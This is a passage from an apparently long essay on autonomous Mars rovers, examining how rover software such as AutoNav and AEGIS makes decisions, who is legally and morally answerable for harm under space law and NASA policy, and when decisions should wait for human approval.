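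The team also developed a physical sense of the machines. A review of the book in The Space Review describes members feeling the rovers' mechanical problems as aches and pains. Vertesi felt a stiffness she associated with Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's bad shoulder joint. In *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI*, Vertesi (2023) recalls engineers in tears when dust storms threatened the two rovers. She calls this care and traces it to daily work, joint achievements and shared responsibility.

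From these observations she argues against what she calls the replacement myth, the belief that machines can and will take over from people. When companies design for replacement, she writes, they leave people with "ghost work", dull piecemeal tasks, such as labelling data, that programmers hope to automate later. She also holds that automation doesn't cut costs, but removes low-status workers and makes the high-status ones who remain more expensive. She sees a better arrangement in rover teams. The rover's cameras detect infrared light that human eyes can't, but its software can't produce scientific findings, which come from experts discussing what the instruments recorded. She claims that many of AI's ethical problems vanish when companies build such teams, but concedes that others remain.

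Vertesi's observations are stronger than that claim. Several of the problems she lists, such as surveillance and biased data, are absent from Mars because the rovers study rocks, and a fully automatic rover would avoid them too. Teamwork alone doesn't prevent the harms a rover can do there, such as contamination or lost evidence. She also has ties to the institution she praises, since she has consulted for NASA teams and was on a JPL advisory council when the article appeared.

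Vertesi's fieldwork for the book also concerned rovers that drove only about 5 per cent of their distance autonomously. The habits she saw may change now that software picks most of the path. Newer research on the Perseverance team includes an ethnographic study by Kim-Castet, Alper Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), but it lasted just five sols.

*More than machines*, an opinion essay in The Space Review, argues that mission controllers once debated every decision and felt close to their robots, but now "increasingly monitor rather than direct". The essay offers no data for this, and Perseverance's record is mixed. Its team still sets destinations, draws keep-out zones and rewrites settings after a failed drive, which is more than monitoring. But nobody on Earth chose most of the rover's path, and nobody could watch those drives as they happened. The more realistic worry is that people will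 set the limits, look at the results, and gradually understand less of what happens in between.

### The doubtful hollow again

A program like Ethan needs ranked concerns to choose between crossing the hollow, going round it and examining it first. If delay has rank 1, people then have to decide whether contaminating Mars is worse than losing the rover.

| Choice | Ranks if contamination is worst | Ranks if losing the rover is worst |
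|---|---|---|
| Cross the hollow | 3 | 2 |
| Go round | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Examine it first | 1 | 1 |

The program examines the hollow under either ranking. If the instruments can't help, it goes around the hollow under one ranking and crosses it under the other, so the people who wrote the ranking have made the decision. Because probabilities don't count, the program would take the detour under the first of these rankings however risky the detour was, just as it would under the strict prohibition.

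The result also depends on which risks the planner reports. An examination might lead to the detour in 1 case in 1,000. If the planner counted that as a risk to the rover, examining and going round would have the same ranks, so the program would treat them as equally good, although their expected losses are 1.0 and 3.4 sols. A weighted score like the one on Winfield's robots would distinguish them, but someone would then have to decide how many sols of lost work are equivalent to contamination.

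The most serious problem arises if nobody has recorded in the planner's data that the hollow might be a special region. Crossing then breaks none of its rules, so the planner crosses. A proof that it follows its ethical policy would still hold, because the mistake is in its information, not its reasoning.

AutoNav needs a person to mark the hollow and could not suggest examining it, because the software searches only through turns and arcs. Arkin's governor is similarly limited because it mainly vetoes or adjusts what other software proposes. Bremner and colleagues address this with a planner that generates new actions when every proposed action would let a human come to harm. In their experiment, though, the planner used a rule of thumb written for that situation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't generalise well.

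People on Earth are more likely to think of the extra sol. They might also notice that the hollow is interesting for the same reason it is risky, since many Mars scientists hope to find ground where microbes could grow. But the team has to see the hollow before the rover reaches it. If the rover comes across it on the second sol of a weekend plan, the team can't discuss it first unless the software has a rule to stop at such ground.

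### Surprises, disagreement and rules that conflict

Ethan's designers intended it to handle unforeseen situations. In the collision scenario, the Rules of the Air require the aircraft to turn right, and when this fails its ordinary plans would have it turn right again. Ethan instead breaks the rule and turns left, then returns to base when the other aircraft matches that move too. This is an advantage over a program that can only follow rules. However, the designers wrote the alternative routes by hand for each scenario, so they had foreseen these situations. Moor regards the lack of common-sense knowledge as probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, and a planner would need such knowledge to handle an unfamiliar hazard on Mars.

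Built-in limits work well in unexpected situations if the software detects a problem and can safely stop, as it did in November 2024. They fail when the software doesn't detect the problem, such as a smooth sand trap. The team is best at understanding new situations, but often learns of them hours later.

Disagreement about values is a harder problem for any system that needs its priorities set in advance. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that people do not agree on the key moral values or on how to decide between competing rules. Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for their tests because no agreed code exists even for simple scenarios. Another system in the 2018 survey, GenEth, learns its principle from the judgements of professional ethicists. This approach would help where ethicists agree, but Cockell and Smith would give it different answers about Martian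 microbes, and someone would have to choose whose answers to use.

Mission teams may not know what they want until they have talked it through. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars surface operations, observed that scientists and engineers form their intent gradually, over many rounds of discussion. It contrasts this with research on autonomy, which focuses on how a spacecraft can carry out an intent that is already perfectly formulated. This is the best evidence for keeping the team involved, since a fixed ranking or penalty would cut the discussion short. But the discussion covers only the values its members raise, and people outside the mission also have a stake in Mars.

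When rules conflict, Ethan follows its ranking, which works as long as the ranking is complete. Its designers describe a case in which two contexts overlap, each with its own list of concerns, and no ranking compares items across the lists, so the program can't determine which plan is better. Even a single one of Asimov's laws can fail to settle a choice, for instance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Later work has begun to deal with changing contexts. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Ghosh and Smith have combined ethical logic with formal verification for such cases and demonstrated the method on an unmanned aircraft.

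If AutoNav finds no path within its limits, it stops the rover. In the spring of 2024, according to NASA JPL, boulders cut Perseverance's drives from over a hundred metres a sol to tens of metres, until the team rerouted the rover through a dune field. When limits conflict, waiting is usually safest for a parked rover, and it gives the team time to debate which limit to relax. A spacecraft descending towards the surface can't wait, so people have to rank its priorities before it arrives.

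## Who is answerable for what an autonomous system does on Mars?

People set a rover's limits and priorities, so any harm it does can be traced to a human decision. That decision may have been made years earlier by people who never imagined the situation. International law holds a state answerable, whoever or whatever made the choice. Agencies try to assign responsibility to particular officials through their AI policies. Philosophers disagree about whether there are some harms for which nobody is to blame.

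### The state behind the machine

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's mission needs the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". If a company's rover broke the treaty, the government could not excuse itself by blaming the company or its software. When an international organisation such as the European Space Agency (ESA) runs a mission, both the organisation and its members that have joined the treaty are responsible.

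Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a spacecraft "jurisdiction and control" over it, even on another planet. Control here means legal authority, so the state keeps it even if no one can steer the spacecraft. Ownership does not change either, so another country may not take parts from a lander that has stopped working.

Article VII makes a state liable for damage that a space object causes to other states or their citizens if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can therefore be liable for a single mission. The British lander Beagle 2, for example, left for Mars in 2003 aboard an ESA orbiter, on a Russian rocket launched from Kazakhstan. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that Article VII does not explicitly require fault, or even a wrongful act, but leaves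 the exact basis of liability open.

### Why damage in space requires fault

The Liability Convention, which entered into force in September 1972 according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office, elaborates on Article VII with two rules, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. If a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable" and must pay even if everyone involved was careful. If a space object damages another state's space object anywhere else, the launching state pays only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible".

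The usual explanation is that people on the ground take no part in spaceflight and can't protect themselves from falling debris. States that operate spacecraft have chosen to accept the dangers of spaceflight, so they have to show that another operator did something wrong.

The Convention doesn't define fault, and no tribunal has settled what it means in space. The best-known claim came from Canada, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canadian territory in 1978. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars to settle the claim, but the debris had fallen on Earth, where the Convention doesn't require proof of fault.

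Lawyers commonly treat fault as either intent or negligence, with negligence meaning a failure to take the care a reasonable operator would have taken. Software can't be negligent because it isn't a person. If a rover's software chose the damaging path, the claimant has to find an earlier human mistake, perhaps in the design, the testing, the map or the approval of the drive. The designers may have finished years earlier, and the people who approved the drive didn't choose the path. Most of the records belong to the state defending the claim. Ioana Bratu, Arno Lodder and Tina van der Linden, writing about autonomous space objects in 2021, call this problem a "liability gap".

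The gap is narrower than the term suggests. A team that sends out badly tested software, or ignores a known weakness in it, is negligent in the ordinary sense. The difficult case is when everyone took reasonable care and the software still chose badly. The claimant then receives nothing, as would also happen if a careful human driver had made the mistake.

The Convention also covers a collision between two states' machines that damages a third state's spacecraft. Under Article IV of the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (McGill University's copy), the third state can demand full compensation from either state if the two are jointly liable. They then split the compensation according to their shares of fault, or equally if nobody can establish the shares. This would help when two autonomous rovers' decisions are hard to separate, but the third state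 still has to prove that someone was at fault.

The liability rule for damage in space covers spacecraft and the people and property on board. A state could not use it to claim compensation for a crushed rock layer or a contaminated aquifer on Mars, because Mars belongs to nobody. Those harms fall under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty and planetary protection policy, neither of which provides compensation.

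### Supervising a machine nobody can watch

A strict reading of "continuing supervision" might require someone to watch a private rover all the time. That would rule out every private mission to the Martian surface, because the light delay and gaps in radio contact make constant watching impossible.

Space lawyers generally understand the phrase as a duty to oversee the operator rather than each movement of the spacecraft. In 2013 the UN General Assembly recommended methods such as on-site inspections and reporting requirements, backed by the power to suspend or revoke an authorisation. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 allows licences to require inspections and lets the government order an activity to stop if it breaches international obligations. A regulator can use all these powers on Earth, where it can visit the operator's offices and read its records.

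This reading is sensible, but it leaves a problem with software that changes after launch. Perseverance's team has raised the tilt limit from 16 to 24 degrees and switched off a standard fault response for one drive, and it added Global Localization about five years after landing. A private operator could make similar changes, so its rover might gradually come to behave differently from the one a government authorised. Supervision would then mean little unless the operator had to report such changes and obtain approval for the important ones, though the treaty doesn't specify which those are.

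The United States has also lacked a clear process for authorising unusual private activities in space. In August 2025 a presidential order told the Commerce Department to propose one.

### NASA's ethical framework

Perseverance is a government mission, so the United States answers for it directly under Article VI. *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLarney, Gawdiak et al., 2021) provides guidance on who should answer for AI within the agency. It adapts five principles from the consulting firm Gartner: AI should be fair, explainable and transparent, accountable, secure and safe, and human-centric and beneficial to society. It adds a sixth, that AI should be scientifically and technically robust.

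The framework lists robotic rovers as one use of AI. It notes that many NASA systems will work where human help is slow to arrive, and says they should "gracefully degrade or fail while waiting for human guidance". It also says people should remain in charge and give guidance "at the right decision points". For Perseverance, those points are mostly before or after a drive.

McLarney and colleagues want ultimate responsibility for an AI system to lie with individuals, "or perhaps a hierarchy of individuals", with someone responsible for each subsystem as well as for the whole. But they also allow the responsibility to rest with a part of NASA or with NASA as a whole. This weakens the principle considerably, because if NASA as a whole is responsible, no particular person has to explain why a tilt of 24 degrees was judged safe.

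The framework's advice on records is more useful. It says that after a spacecraft incident, NASA "and other authorities" should be able to trace the AI's decisions and determine faults accurately. A state making a claim under the Liability Convention would need such evidence, but the framework gives that state no right to see the logs.

None of this is binding. The framework uses "must" for a strong recommendation and reserves "shall" for formal policy, though it also uses "shall" in a list of safeguards for learning systems. In August 2026 NASA still presented the framework on its website as the guide to its use of AI.

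### What binds NASA

Binding rules on AI come from the White House. The main one is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget sent to all federal agencies. It requires special safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, health and safety, or strategic assets. Strategic assets include "high-value property".

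Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. According to a footnote, a safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve the action, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable.

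The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a specific system, but must give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Kevin Murphy was NASA's acting chief AI officer in July 2026, according to the agency's *AI Inventory* page. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, unless a waiver applies.

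It is unclear whether these safeguards cover AutoNav. There is a good case that they should, because its output directs the wheels without a person in between, and a rover that costs billions is high-value property. But Vought excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which seems to describe AutoNav's published design of fixed arcs, penalties and safety checks. Under the memorandum, agencies must also presume that certain uses are high-impact, including vehicles and craft on land, at sea, in the air or underground that could seriously injure people. That is not a risk on Mars until crews arrive.

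NASA included AutoNav in its 2024 inventory of AI uses, so it has treated the software as AI. For 2025 the agency reported 425 uses, up from 18 the year before, mainly because it began to count research and development projects. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided they didn't meet the criteria. A spokeswoman said the agency currently had one high-impact use. FedScoop doesn't identify any of these uses, so its report doesn't show whether NASA classifies AutoNav as high-impact.

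Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it can be hard to tell whether a system meets the test, since AI often only informs a person. This is less of a problem for AutoNav than for software that suggests a route to a human planner. If the planner approves the suggestion without much thought, the software has effectively made the decision, but the agency can argue that the software falls outside the rules.

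Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA as a contractor, which complicates the chain of responsibility. The legal definition of "agency" in Vought's memorandum excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors. However, the memorandum also covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so NASA keeps its duties even when a contractor operates the rover.

NASA's AI Strategy Board provides high-level supervision, and its charter covers federally owned assets at the laboratory. The charter makes the deputy administrator the board's chair and sole decision-maker (NASA, 2025). The board reviews risk assessments and waiver procedures and normally meets every quarter, so it can set policy for rovers but can't supervise their drives.

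Some of NASA's documents refer to rules that are no longer in force. The charter cites a 2023 executive order that President Trump had revoked eight days before the charter took effect, and the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 later replaced. NASA (2024) wrote a compliance plan for that memorandum. M-25-21 required every agency to publish a new plan within 180 days.

In April 2026, NASA's list of charters, interim directives and policy statements had two entries specifically about AI: the board's charter and a rule on AI-generated media. The list doesn't include the agency's main policy directives and procedural requirements, which contain binding rules for its software and projects.

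Even if the White House safeguards apply to AutoNav, they would do little to help a foreign state whose lander it damaged. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, and its impact assessments focus on matters such as privacy, civil rights and costs. They do not specifically cover scientific evidence on Mars or other countries' spacecraft.

### Europe and China

Europe's clearest requirements are technical ones in the ECSS operations standard, such as an off switch for each autonomous function. They bind a mission when its contracts adopt them. ECSS also publishes an advisory handbook on machine learning. ESA does not appear to have published an ethical policy for autonomous planetary missions.

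The China National Space Administration, whose rover Zhurong worked on Mars in 2021 and 2022, does not either. A Chinese government expert committee issued general ethical norms for AI in 2021. Under these norms, humans are ultimately responsible and should be able to suspend an AI system at any time. No Mars rover can literally meet that last requirement, because there are gaps in radio contact.

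| Text | Legal force | Does it cover machines on Mars? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Binds states that have joined | Yes, but it doesn't mention autonomy |
| Liability Convention | Binds states that have joined | Yes, for damage to another state's spacecraft |
| M-25-21, by Vought | Binds US federal agencies | Possibly, depending on how NASA classifies the software |
| Framework by McLarney and colleagues | Advises NASA staff | Yes, it names rovers |
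| ECSS operations standard | Binds where a contract adopts it | Yes, it covers autonomy in deep space |
| China's 2021 AI norms | Advise | Only in general terms |

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Even if a state pays for the damage, people may still want to know who was to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines, nobody may be to blame. We normally hold an operator or manufacturer responsible because they could control a machine and predict what it would do. If a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, its makers may lose that ability without being careless. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

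Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a robot decides for itself to attack people who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could make bad choices, its commander did not order the attack, and punishing the robot would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks killing in war is acceptable only if someone can justly be held responsible for it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

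Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the argument relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Holding people responsible can involve judging their character, asking them to justify what they did, or making them put something right. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving punishment. Tigard also thinks these practices can partly include machines, for instance when we correct a harmful system.

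Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, also writing about weapons, offer a different reply. Society can decide how reliable a machine must be and hold its makers to that standard. If the machine meets that standard and still causes harm, there may be nobody to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a storm worse than any it was designed for. On this view, having nobody to blame isn't always a defect in our moral practices.

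For current rovers, the replies are more convincing than the original argument. AutoNav does not learn on Mars in the way Matthias described, and engineers can reconstruct why it chose a path if the rover has sent back enough data. The harm also differs from the killings that concern Sparrow, because a damaged lander can be replaced, though the observations it would have made may not be. Matthias's problem would still arise with a rover that rewrote its own driving rules from experience.

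### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to specify what people need in order to remain responsible for an autonomous system. Their account of meaningful human control has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

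Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or hold a stop button, so a rover on Mars could satisfy both. A person with a stop button might still fail them by pressing it without understanding the situation. The system that has to respond to reasons can include people and institutions as well as the machine, so a rover doesn't need moral concepts if its team reliably turns the team's reasons into limits on what the rover does.

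### A rover damages another state's lander

Suppose that a rover from country A drives autonomously near a working lander from country B. A cable runs from the lander across the sand to an instrument, and a wheel tears it. AutoNav-style software would not treat a cable lying on the sand as a hazard. The case is invented, and who is answerable depends on what happened beforehand:

| Version | What went wrong |
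|---|---|
| Small zone | The team knew the rover's position could be off by 35 metres, but drew a keep-out zone reaching only 20 metres from the lander and its cable |
| Wrong position | The zone reached 50 metres, but a well-tested positioning program matched the rover's view to the wrong part of the map |
| Unknown lander | Country B had landed recently without publishing the location, and A's map was older than the landing |

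With the small zone, B has a good claim under the Liability Convention, because a careful team would have made the zone larger than the known error. Tracking also fails, because the team had a reason to protect the lander and knew the relevant fact, but set up the drive so that the rover could hit the cable while appearing to obey its limits. If the people who drew and approved the zone understood the rover's positioning error, tracing succeeds, and they are both answerable and open to blame.

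The wrong position is harder to judge. If the program had passed 264 tests without an error, as Global Localization did, and each test was an independent trial under similar conditions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. B could argue that a careful operator would not rely on one such reading beside someone else's lander. A could reply that no one had ever seen the program fail and that the zone was generous. Unless the team had ignored some warning, A's argument seems stronger, and B would probably get no compensation.

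Tracking arguably succeeds here despite the accident, because control can't require a perfect result every time and the system would have protected the lander in nearly all similar drives. Tracing can also succeed if the engineers who approved the program understood its test record and accepted that they would have to answer for its errors. B could then get a proper explanation from someone who isn't to blame. This supports Tigard's view that responsibility is broader than punishment, although an explanation doesn't cover the cost of the cable.

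If A's team did not know about the lander, A is probably not at fault. Tracking fails in one respect, because the rover could not respond to the most important fact. B caused much of that failure by not sharing the lander's location. The judgment about A changes if its team had heard about the landing and drove anyway, because it could have waited for a new map or asked B where the lander was.

In all three versions, tracing becomes harder as a mission ages. Opportunity worked for more than 14 years after it landed, long enough for many of a rover's builders to move on. The team may still have a record of who approved a limit when nobody remembers why it has that value. The signature that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI would identify an official, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition also requires a person who understands the system.

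A and B could agree on who pays for damage before either lands. They could each agree to pay for damage they cause regardless of fault, as the Convention already requires for damage on Earth. Partners in joint space missions often sign cross-waivers instead, under which each bears its own losses and promises not to claim against the other. Under a cross-waiver, B would generally have to repair or replace its own equipment even in the small-zone version, where A's team was plainly careless.

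## Which decisions should wait for a person, and how is approval given?

The mission team can prevent damage, such as a wheel tearing a cable, by deciding in advance which choices the rover may make alone and which must wait until someone on Earth has looked. An agreement about who pays helps only after the damage is done. Waiting for a person usually uses up at least a sol of the rover's working life, so a team that reserved every choice for itself would get very little done.

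### Four tests for reserving a decision

A decision seldom needs approval in advance if the team can reverse a mistake. The rover loses only a few minutes if AutoNav takes an inefficient route around a boulder, but it may get stuck permanently if AutoNav drives it into deep sand.

Some irreversible decisions still can't wait, such as those during a landing. A rover parked on firm ground can usually hold still for days.

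The size of the possible loss matters too. A badly aimed photograph wastes far less than a badly placed drill.

Waiting also makes sense only if a person would have better information than the rover's software. People on Earth can consult geologists, orbital maps and records of earlier drives. But the rover has close-up pictures of the ground ahead, which may not have reached Earth yet, and waiting for approval from someone with less information than the software delays the drive without making it safer.

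A decision is critical if an error in it would be irreversible or could cause the loss of the mission, a life or the evidence the mission went to find. Critical decisions should wait for a person whenever they can wait and the person would judge better than the system.

Perseverance's team already has people decide whether to place instruments over freshly ground rock, a decision that meets all four tests. To study the inside of a rock, the rover grinds away the dusty surface with its drill, then holds two instruments 2.55 and 4.8 centimetres over the fresh patch. People always look at pictures of the patch before the rover places the instruments, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. Nobody can predict the rock's new shape precisely enough for such small clearances, and occasionally the rock breaks apart,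 as one did on sol 562. An instrument could break if it hit a raised edge, the rock will still be there if the team waits, and the pictures contain information that nobody had when the team planned the grinding.

| Decision | Could the team undo an error? | Can it wait? | Would a person know more? | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way to turn at a boulder | Usually | Yes, at a high cost in distance | Rarely, because the rover has the closer view | AutoNav |
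| Which rock to measure just after a drive | Mostly, by measuring another | Often not, if the rover is about to move on | No, because the pictures haven't reached Earth | AEGIS, the targeting software |
| Where to hold an instrument over a ground patch | Not if it hits the rock | Yes | Yes, once the pictures arrive | People |
| How steep a slope AutoNav may accept | Not if the rover tips over | Yes | Yes, with the help of simulations | People |
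| When to open a parachute during landing | No | No | No | Software, within limits that people set |

### When waiting pays

A simple rule combines the tests. Suppose the machine errs with probability m and a person with probability h. An error costs C and waiting costs D, both measured in sols. If the machine acts at once, the expected loss is m × C. If it waits for the person, the expected loss is h × C, plus D for the delay. Waiting is therefore better when

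(m − h) × C > D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine errs 2 per cent of the time (m = 0.02), a person errs 0.5 per cent of the time (h = 0.005), and waiting for the person delays the decision by one sol.

| Cost of an error | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sol | 0.015 sols | 1 sol | Let the machine act |
| 67 sols | About 1 sol | 1 sol | Either |
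| 1,000 sols | 15 sols | 1 sol | Wait |

If the person errs as often as the machine or more often, waiting never pays, however much an error costs.

Perseverance's team made a similar trade without writing it as a formula. Each grinding used to take three planning cycles, and the team spent the first taking close-up pictures and checking possible targets. A tool called Target Wizard then cut most of the checks from hours to seconds, so the team dropped the first cycle. Without the close-ups, the team knew less precisely where the drill would touch the rock. It lowered the required confidence in the drill's position from 99.7 to 87 per cent for checks where an error would lose only time or data, for example by leaving a patch too shallow to be flat, but kept 99.7 per cent for checks that protect the hardware. Verma and colleagues report that the first six grindings under the new routine all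 went well.

The team still has people look at the finished patch, but it is working on automating a related check. A function called Go and Hover could let the rover do close-up science after an autonomous drive without waiting for people to confirm that the terrain is safe for the arm.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows the error rate, m, of a new piece of software. Global Localization, the rover's positioning program, made no errors in testing, but that record is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from zero to about 1.1 per cent. If an error loses 1,000 sols and a person never errs, waiting for a person could avoid an expected loss of between 0 and 11 sols. If the wait takes one sol, the test record is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait.

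A person's error rate is no easier to estimate, and it depends on who is available. Rover planners, who write the driving commands, train half-time for up to a year, and sometimes longer. In February 2024, Perseverance's robotic operations team lost 17.2 per cent of its members within a week to layoffs and one planned departure. The remaining staff covered every planning shift for the rest of that month but had to stop some fault investigations.

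To use the rule, the team also needs a value for C in sols, and people don't agree on one for harms such as contamination. If the damage falls on another country's lander, a team that counts only its own lost sols will set C too low. For harms like these, the team can forbid the machine to decide at all, however many sols it loses by waiting. But someone usually has to mark the danger first, as with the doubtful hollow.

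A further assumption is that the person really makes the decision. People who get recommendations from a usually reliable machine tend to check them less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to flag events, students using it missed more of them than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

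To add deference to the rule, suppose a reviewer accepts the machine's proposal unexamined in a fraction r of cases, and otherwise judges as well as before. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of (1 − r) × (m − h) × C. With the invented figures and an error that loses 1,000 sols, waiting saves an expected 15 sols if the reviewer never defers, and 1.5 if the reviewer defers nine times in ten. If the reviewer defers in more than about 93 per cent of cases, the delay loses more time than the review saves. The signed approval would still make the decision look better supervised than it was.

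### From flight rules to the decision to send

Approval for a drive on Mars starts with flight rules, which are written limits on what a team may command. People agree on these rules long before anyone plans the drive, while nobody is pressing for an exception. A planner who wants to exceed a limit normally has to ask someone more senior for a waiver.

Perseverance has a limit on how often a brake may close while its motor is still turning too fast, which can damage both. Each driving and steering motor is allowed five such events for the whole mission. This limit works like a flight rule, though Verma and colleagues don't call it one. By sol 1052, in early February 2024, the right rear steering motor had used three of its five, with 72 per cent of the rover's expected driving still to come. The team stopped driving for two weeks, traced the fault to pairs of brakes that shared a control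 channel, and changed nine software settings before driving again.

The waiting rule supports that stop. If the rover had 2,000 useful sols left, an invented figure, two weeks without driving would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing the rover by at least 0.7 percentage points. The stop probably lost less than two weeks of work, since a parked rover can still study the rocks around it.

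Other limits are set as numbers in the software. The team raised AutoNav's tilt limit from 16 degrees to 24 in two steps, the second after two drives up towards the crater rim had stopped short. The team kept a separate emergency limit of 25 degrees. The rover checks its measured tilt against this limit eight times a second and halts if the tilt exceeds it. The changes gave the path planner more freedom but narrowed the gap between the two limits from 9 degrees to 1.

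For each drive, the rover planners choose waypoints, or fixed places along the route, and draw keep-in and keep-out zones around them. During the drive, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones as the rover's position becomes less certain. Planners no longer type every command by hand. One driver says in Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* that they point to places on the terrain and the tools "automatically generate the desired commands for us to review".

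The team then runs the commands through a simulation of the rover. The simulation can reveal a command that the flight software would reject or a path that would tip the rover. But it tests only the terrain in the model, so it won't reveal a patch of soft sand that nobody has recognised.

On NASA's rover missions, specialists in areas such as driving, the arm and power generally review the finished plan together before a manager approves sending it to the rover. This approval is the last point at which a person can be sure of stopping the plan.

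### AEGIS and approval of criteria

With AEGIS, people approve a description of the rocks they want and see the chosen rock only after the rover has fired a laser at it. They work this way because Perseverance often finishes a drive with hours of daylight and power left, but scientists haven't yet seen the new place and can't pick anything to measure. Without AEGIS, they would have to leave the time unused or point the instrument blind.

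Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) describe how the system works in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*. Before the drive, the team decides where the camera should point and sets a "scene profile", which covers properties such as a rock's size, brightness, shape and distance. After the drive, the rover takes a pair of pictures, and a program called Rockster finds edges in them and joins these into outlines of rocks. AEGIS discards the rocks that are too small, out of range or unsafe to aim at, and ranks the rest by the profile. The rover then points its SuperCam instrument at the top-ranked rock and typically fires about 300 laser pulses, which turn tiny spots of the rock into glowing plasma. The light from the plasma reveals the chemistry of those spots.

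On Perseverance, AEGIS favours pale bedrock by default. Where there is none, it often picks a loose stone and occasionally pale soil between the stones. After one autonomous drive, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing the low sun. The software found no usable target, so the rover measured nothing. The team pointed the camera away from the west on later drives. The error was tolerable because it left the rover unharmed and the team could see what had gone wrong.

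Pointing SuperCam too near the sun could damage the instrument, and its laser could damage the rover. AEGIS avoids unsafe targets and drops a target if the rover or its arm has moved since AEGIS selected it. The rover's ordinary software checks every command again. According to JPL's current AEGIS page, AEGIS has never triggered those protections on Perseverance.

The best-known accuracy figures for the AEGIS software come from Curiosity, which has used it routinely since May 2016. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, the software picked the material that scientists most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. Over roughly the first four years of routine use, the rates were above 86 per cent for AEGIS and below 20 per cent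 for blind pointing.

Neither comparison shows how AEGIS would do against a geologist. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) argues that a fair test must give people the same pictures and time to decide that the software had. The percentages also measure how often AEGIS hit the kind of material scientists had asked for, which is easier than finding the most interesting rock in view.

Letting AEGIS choose is still easy to justify. If it misses the preferred material 14 per cent of the time and a person never would, waiting for the person yields at most 14 more good measurements per 100 targets. When the rover is about to drive on, waiting means losing the measurement altogether.

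AEGIS is now in routine use. By 11 May 2026, it had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, according to JPL. During an 83-sol campaign in 2024, SuperCam measured 112 targets, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS. The software selected all of the targets in 12 of the 48 plans the team sent during the campaign.

One poorly chosen rock does little harm by itself, but people base larger decisions on the results. In a case JPL describes, measurements of AEGIS's targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was after, so the rover moved on without spending time on a sample. If AEGIS had happened to pick unrepresentative rocks, the team might have left a good site, and rovers seldom go back. The harm from a poorly chosen target therefore depends partly on how much weight scientists later give to a handful of measurements.

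Scientists also can't write a profile for something they don't expect. AEGIS has still led to unexpected findings, including the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured. The software chose the rock by its appearance in a photograph, which can't show chlorine, and people noticed that the result was unusual.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

In December 2025 the Perseverance team tried dividing the work differently. An AI model on Earth proposed routes, and people checked them before sending them to Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives on the rim of Jezero Crater, 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The model was Claude, which can interpret images as well as text. Its developer, Anthropic, supplied it and worked with JPL on the test.

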